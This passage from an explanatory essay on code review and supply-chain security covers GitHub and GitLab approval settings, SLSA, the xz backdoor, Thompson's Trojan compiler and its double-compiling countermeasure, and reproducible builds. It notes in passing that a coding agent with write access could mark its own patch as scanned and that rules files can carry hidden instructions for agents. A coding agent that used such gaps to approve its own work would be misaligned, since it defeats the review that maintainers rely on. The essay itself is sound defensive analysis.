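The scan takes little computing time, but someone has to maintain its list of exceptions. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check counts as passed if it is skipped, so a scan that skips documentation could let through a rules file containing hidden instructions. Anyone with write access can also set a check's result, unless the project accepts that result from only one named app. A coding agent with write access could otherwise mark its own patch as scanned.

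Most patches contain no flagged characters, so displaying these characters as code points usually adds no work for reviewers. In a project with Persian or Russian text, it takes up their time, and a bare number means little to most people. The display should therefore include the character's name and the reason for the flag, or reviewers will learn to dismiss it without reading.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from every byte of some content. In practice, different contents have different hashes, so the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "total" do too. Git, the version control software behind GitHub and GitLab, already identifies each commit by a hash that also depends on the commits before it, so recording this hash with an approval takes almost no extra work. But the hash contains no information about what the reviewer saw. If the display misled the reviewer, the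 approval is tied to the deceptive version just as securely as it would be to an honest one, so the scan has to come first.

Hashes would also help with agents' permission prompts. The file that a command such as `python3 setup.py` executes may change between runs. An agent could record the file's hash and ask for permission again if the hash changes.

Approving an exact version is awkward in a busy project because other people have often changed the main branch by the time someone merges a patch, and nobody has reviewed the combined code. Code hosts mostly tie the approval to the change instead of the whole project. GitHub stores the diff that the reviewer approved. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes a similar method that compares patch-ids, which are identifiers computed from the change itself, so an approval can remain valid when the author moves an unchanged patch onto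 newer code.

This is convenient, but the same patch can behave differently when the code around it changes. A call to a harmless function becomes harmful if another patch replaces the function with a harmful one. GitHub's strict setting for required checks requires the author to bring the branch up to date before merging, so the scan and the tests at least run on recent surrounding code. This means more test runs and more waiting.

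Cancelling approvals after a change stops someone from getting a clean patch approved and then adding to it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. But cancellation also creates repeated work. GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests* reports that authors had to seek approval again even when nothing functional had changed. In February 2022 Michael Marshall, a developer of the messaging software Apache Pulsar, had switched on cancellation without realising how much it covered. He proposed going back to the old setting, and Penghui (2022) agreed.

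Coding agents make this trade-off harder because they can answer every review comment with a new commit within minutes. GitHub offers a compromise that keeps older approvals but requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person who added code. It recommends cancelling all older approvals for anyone worried that unapproved code could get into an approved patch. Even cancellation may not be instant. The GitLab user report *Approved merge request can introduce extra unverified changes without requiring a re-approve* describes an old approval that remained valid for a few seconds after a change.

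### What code hosts enforce by default

On GitHub, most of this is optional. Once an administrator protects a branch, GitHub blocks force-pushes by default, which would have hindered the GlassWorm attackers. Required approvals and cancellation are separate settings that someone has to turn on. In rulesets, GitHub's newer system, the rule that requires a pull request doesn't by itself require an approval, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

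Branch protection rules also exempt administrators unless the project chooses otherwise. Applying the rules to administrators helps prevent hasty changes and mistakes, but it helps less against someone who steals an administrator's password and can then edit the rules.

GitHub has closed some gaps. Its *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that an approval would count only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. On protected branches, GitHub also began to reject merges prepared on people's own computers if the contents differed from GitHub's own merge. Since July 2026, projects that use rulesets can restrict who may dismiss a review (GitHub, *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026).

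GitLab's paid tiers cancel approvals by default when a merge request changes after approval. By default, the author of a merge request can't approve it, but other people who add commits to it can. Users can override the project's approval rules for a single merge request unless the project forbids this. In the free tier, approvals are optional, and GitLab has received a request to add automatic cancellation there.

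SLSA, a framework of security levels for software, sets a higher standard. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added requirements for source code (SLSA, 2025). At its highest level, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change and to review its final version. The code host must also give reviewers "a clear representation of the result". SLSA describes this as a readable diff but sets no rule for invisible or lookalike characters, so a host could plausibly meet the requirement and still show a Cyrillic o that looks just like a Latin one.

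SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two people have to review any patch an agent submits under its own name. Projects may exempt a "trusted robot" whose identity and code no single person can influence. A coding agent is a poor candidate for this exemption, since any file it reads can influence what it writes. SLSA (2025) acknowledged in April 2025 that the two-person rule has been controversial among its own contributors. A project with one active maintainer can't follow the rule.

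### The xz release files

Even perfect approval records in a repository are little help if the released program comes from somewhere else. This happened with xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include. On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor affecting ssh, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

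*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) reports that the attacker, known only as Jia Tan, had spent about three years making useful contributions and had become a maintainer. Jia Tan put most of the malicious code into the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The lines that unpacked it during the build were only in the release archives, which Jia Tan prepared and signed, so someone who read every text file in the repository would not have found those lines.

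By contrast, anyone could see that the test files existed, but a diff can't usefully display compressed data, and a compression program obviously needs damaged samples to test with. Freund noticed afterwards that version 5.6.0 didn't use these files in any test. A reviewer could have asked why, much as a maintainer could have questioned GlassWorm's decoding line.

The extra lines in the archive were ordinary text with comments and no reported display mismatch. They worked because few people compare a release archive with its repository. Such a comparison also turns up many harmless differences. Malka cites Stenberg's explanation that maintainers add ready-made manuals and setup scripts to save users work.

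Malka proposes building the program twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Added manuals shouldn't change the finished program, but a backdoor would. However, the comparison can reveal a backdoor only if the malicious code is active during the build. Freund found that Jia Tan's script acted only in builds for certain kinds of Linux package, so two builds of another kind might have matched. And if Jia Tan had also put the unpacking lines in the repository, both builds would have contained the backdoor.

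### Compilers that add code of their own

A project can build from exactly the approved files and still get a program that does something different from what those files specify. In an October 1983 lecture, published the next year, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how this can happen. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already described the problem in 1974, and Cox (2023) calls it very old in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*.

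Thompson imagined a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. It also recognises its own source code and adds both behaviours to every new copy of itself. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, and it will survive in the compiled version. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes the backdoor as leaving "no trace in source anywhere". Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people from untrusted code.

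A reviewer can catch a display mismatch, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks Latin, by carefully inspecting the stored code points, but can't find Thompson's backdoor by inspecting the source. Rebuilding the compiler with itself doesn't expose the backdoor either, because the corrupted compiler produces a matching corrupted copy.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to check. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, the method has three steps:

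1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated, trusted compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler from the first step contains different machine instructions from the suspect compiler because a different program produced it. But it follows the same source code, so it should translate any input in the same way. The compiler produced in the second step should therefore be identical to the suspect if the suspect is uncorrupted. If the suspect contains something extra, the two will differ, unless the trusted compiler has a matching corruption.

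Wheeler proved this formally and tested it on four compilers, including one that had been maliciously corrupted. The largest was GCC, which he checked with a compiler from Intel. He had to use an old version of GCC because Intel's compiler couldn't handle three newer ones. The results didn't match at first. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process was reusing a component instead of rebuilding it as documented. Once he corrected this, the results were identical.

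A match means that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but that source code could still be harmful. People still have to review it, and Wheeler presents the method as a way to let them focus on that review. He also warns that a corrupted system could show reviewers something other than the real source, and advises them to read the source on a separate, trusted machine. The same precaution makes sense for anyone who suspects that their review screen isn't showing the real code.

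### Reproducible builds

Wheeler's final comparison requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Outsiders can then check whether a released program came from the approved source, and so detect an attack that replaces the finished program but leaves the source alone. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, argues that this would be the least visible attack on an open-source project.

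Getting identical output from each build takes work. Cascadian (2026), in *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, says builds differ because of things such as dates, user names, details of the computer and random values.

In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four public registries using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if it differed only in packaging details or in known content that doesn't run. The table covers packages without a signed record of how they were built. The last column multiplies the first two figures.

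| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matches among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The true shares are lower still, because the researchers left out packages that had no link to a public repository. Most of the mismatches they examined had ordinary causes, such as a slightly different version of a build tool, so a registry that blocked every mismatch would block a huge number of legitimate packages.

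Some projects use automation that edits the source after the merge, for example to insert a version number, and then publishes the edited copy. The signed record may name the commit that triggered the automation instead of the one that went into the package. Even a genuine record can therefore point to an approved version that differs slightly from what users install. Only between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had such records. For those packages, using the record instead of guesswork raised the share of successful matches by at most 3.6 percentage points.

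Someone also has to check the builds. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds don't benefit users without independent verifiers and installation tools that act on their findings, and that very few such verifiers exist. Cox wrote that "approximately no one checks" in a passage reproduced in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023).

Google's Go language is an exception. Agwa.name describes Source Spotter, an outside service that rebuilds Go's official tools and compares the results with Google's releases. In theory, Google could give this service alone source code containing a backdoor, so that the rebuild matched a corrupted release. Source Spotter therefore publishes a hash of each source archive it builds, so others can check whether they received the same one.

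### What can still catch a bad change after approval

Tests run the code itself, so misleading text on screen doesn't affect their results. A test that withdraws money and checks the balance would expose the early return in Boucher and Anderson's bank example. It is harder to write a test that would catch their password-leaking function. If the agent that wrote the patch also wrote the tests, someone needs to check that the tests cover the behaviour that matters.

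Malicious code can also stay inactive during testing. The xz backdoor did so under some debugging tools and when Freund first started the ssh server by hand. It caused errors in Valgrind, a program that looks for memory faults, but Jia Tan responded with changes in version 5.6.1 to avoid them. A failed test also warns the attacker if the attacker is responsible for fixing it.

Restricted permissions limit the damage from malicious code that everyone has missed. GlassWorm could have done little in a build job with no network access and no stored keys. Restrictions help less when an attack uses permissions that the program needs to do its job. The xz backdoor ran inside the program that decides who may log in, and a faulty administrator check can do harm without any unusual access.

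Monitoring means watching for the effects of code as it runs. AISI's staff found the malicious pull request this way. Freund found the xz backdoor while investigating logins that took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. It was lucky that the backdoor caused a noticeable delay and that someone was curious enough to look into it. Monitoring may never catch a change that alters one payment in ten thousand or lets in one extra user a year.

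By the time monitoring raises an alarm, the code has already run, but the approval record can still help the team trace it. If the record includes the hash of the approved version, and each release records the version it came from, the team can identify the releases that contain the bad patch and withdraw them. The team can also find other patches from the same agent or account and scan them again.
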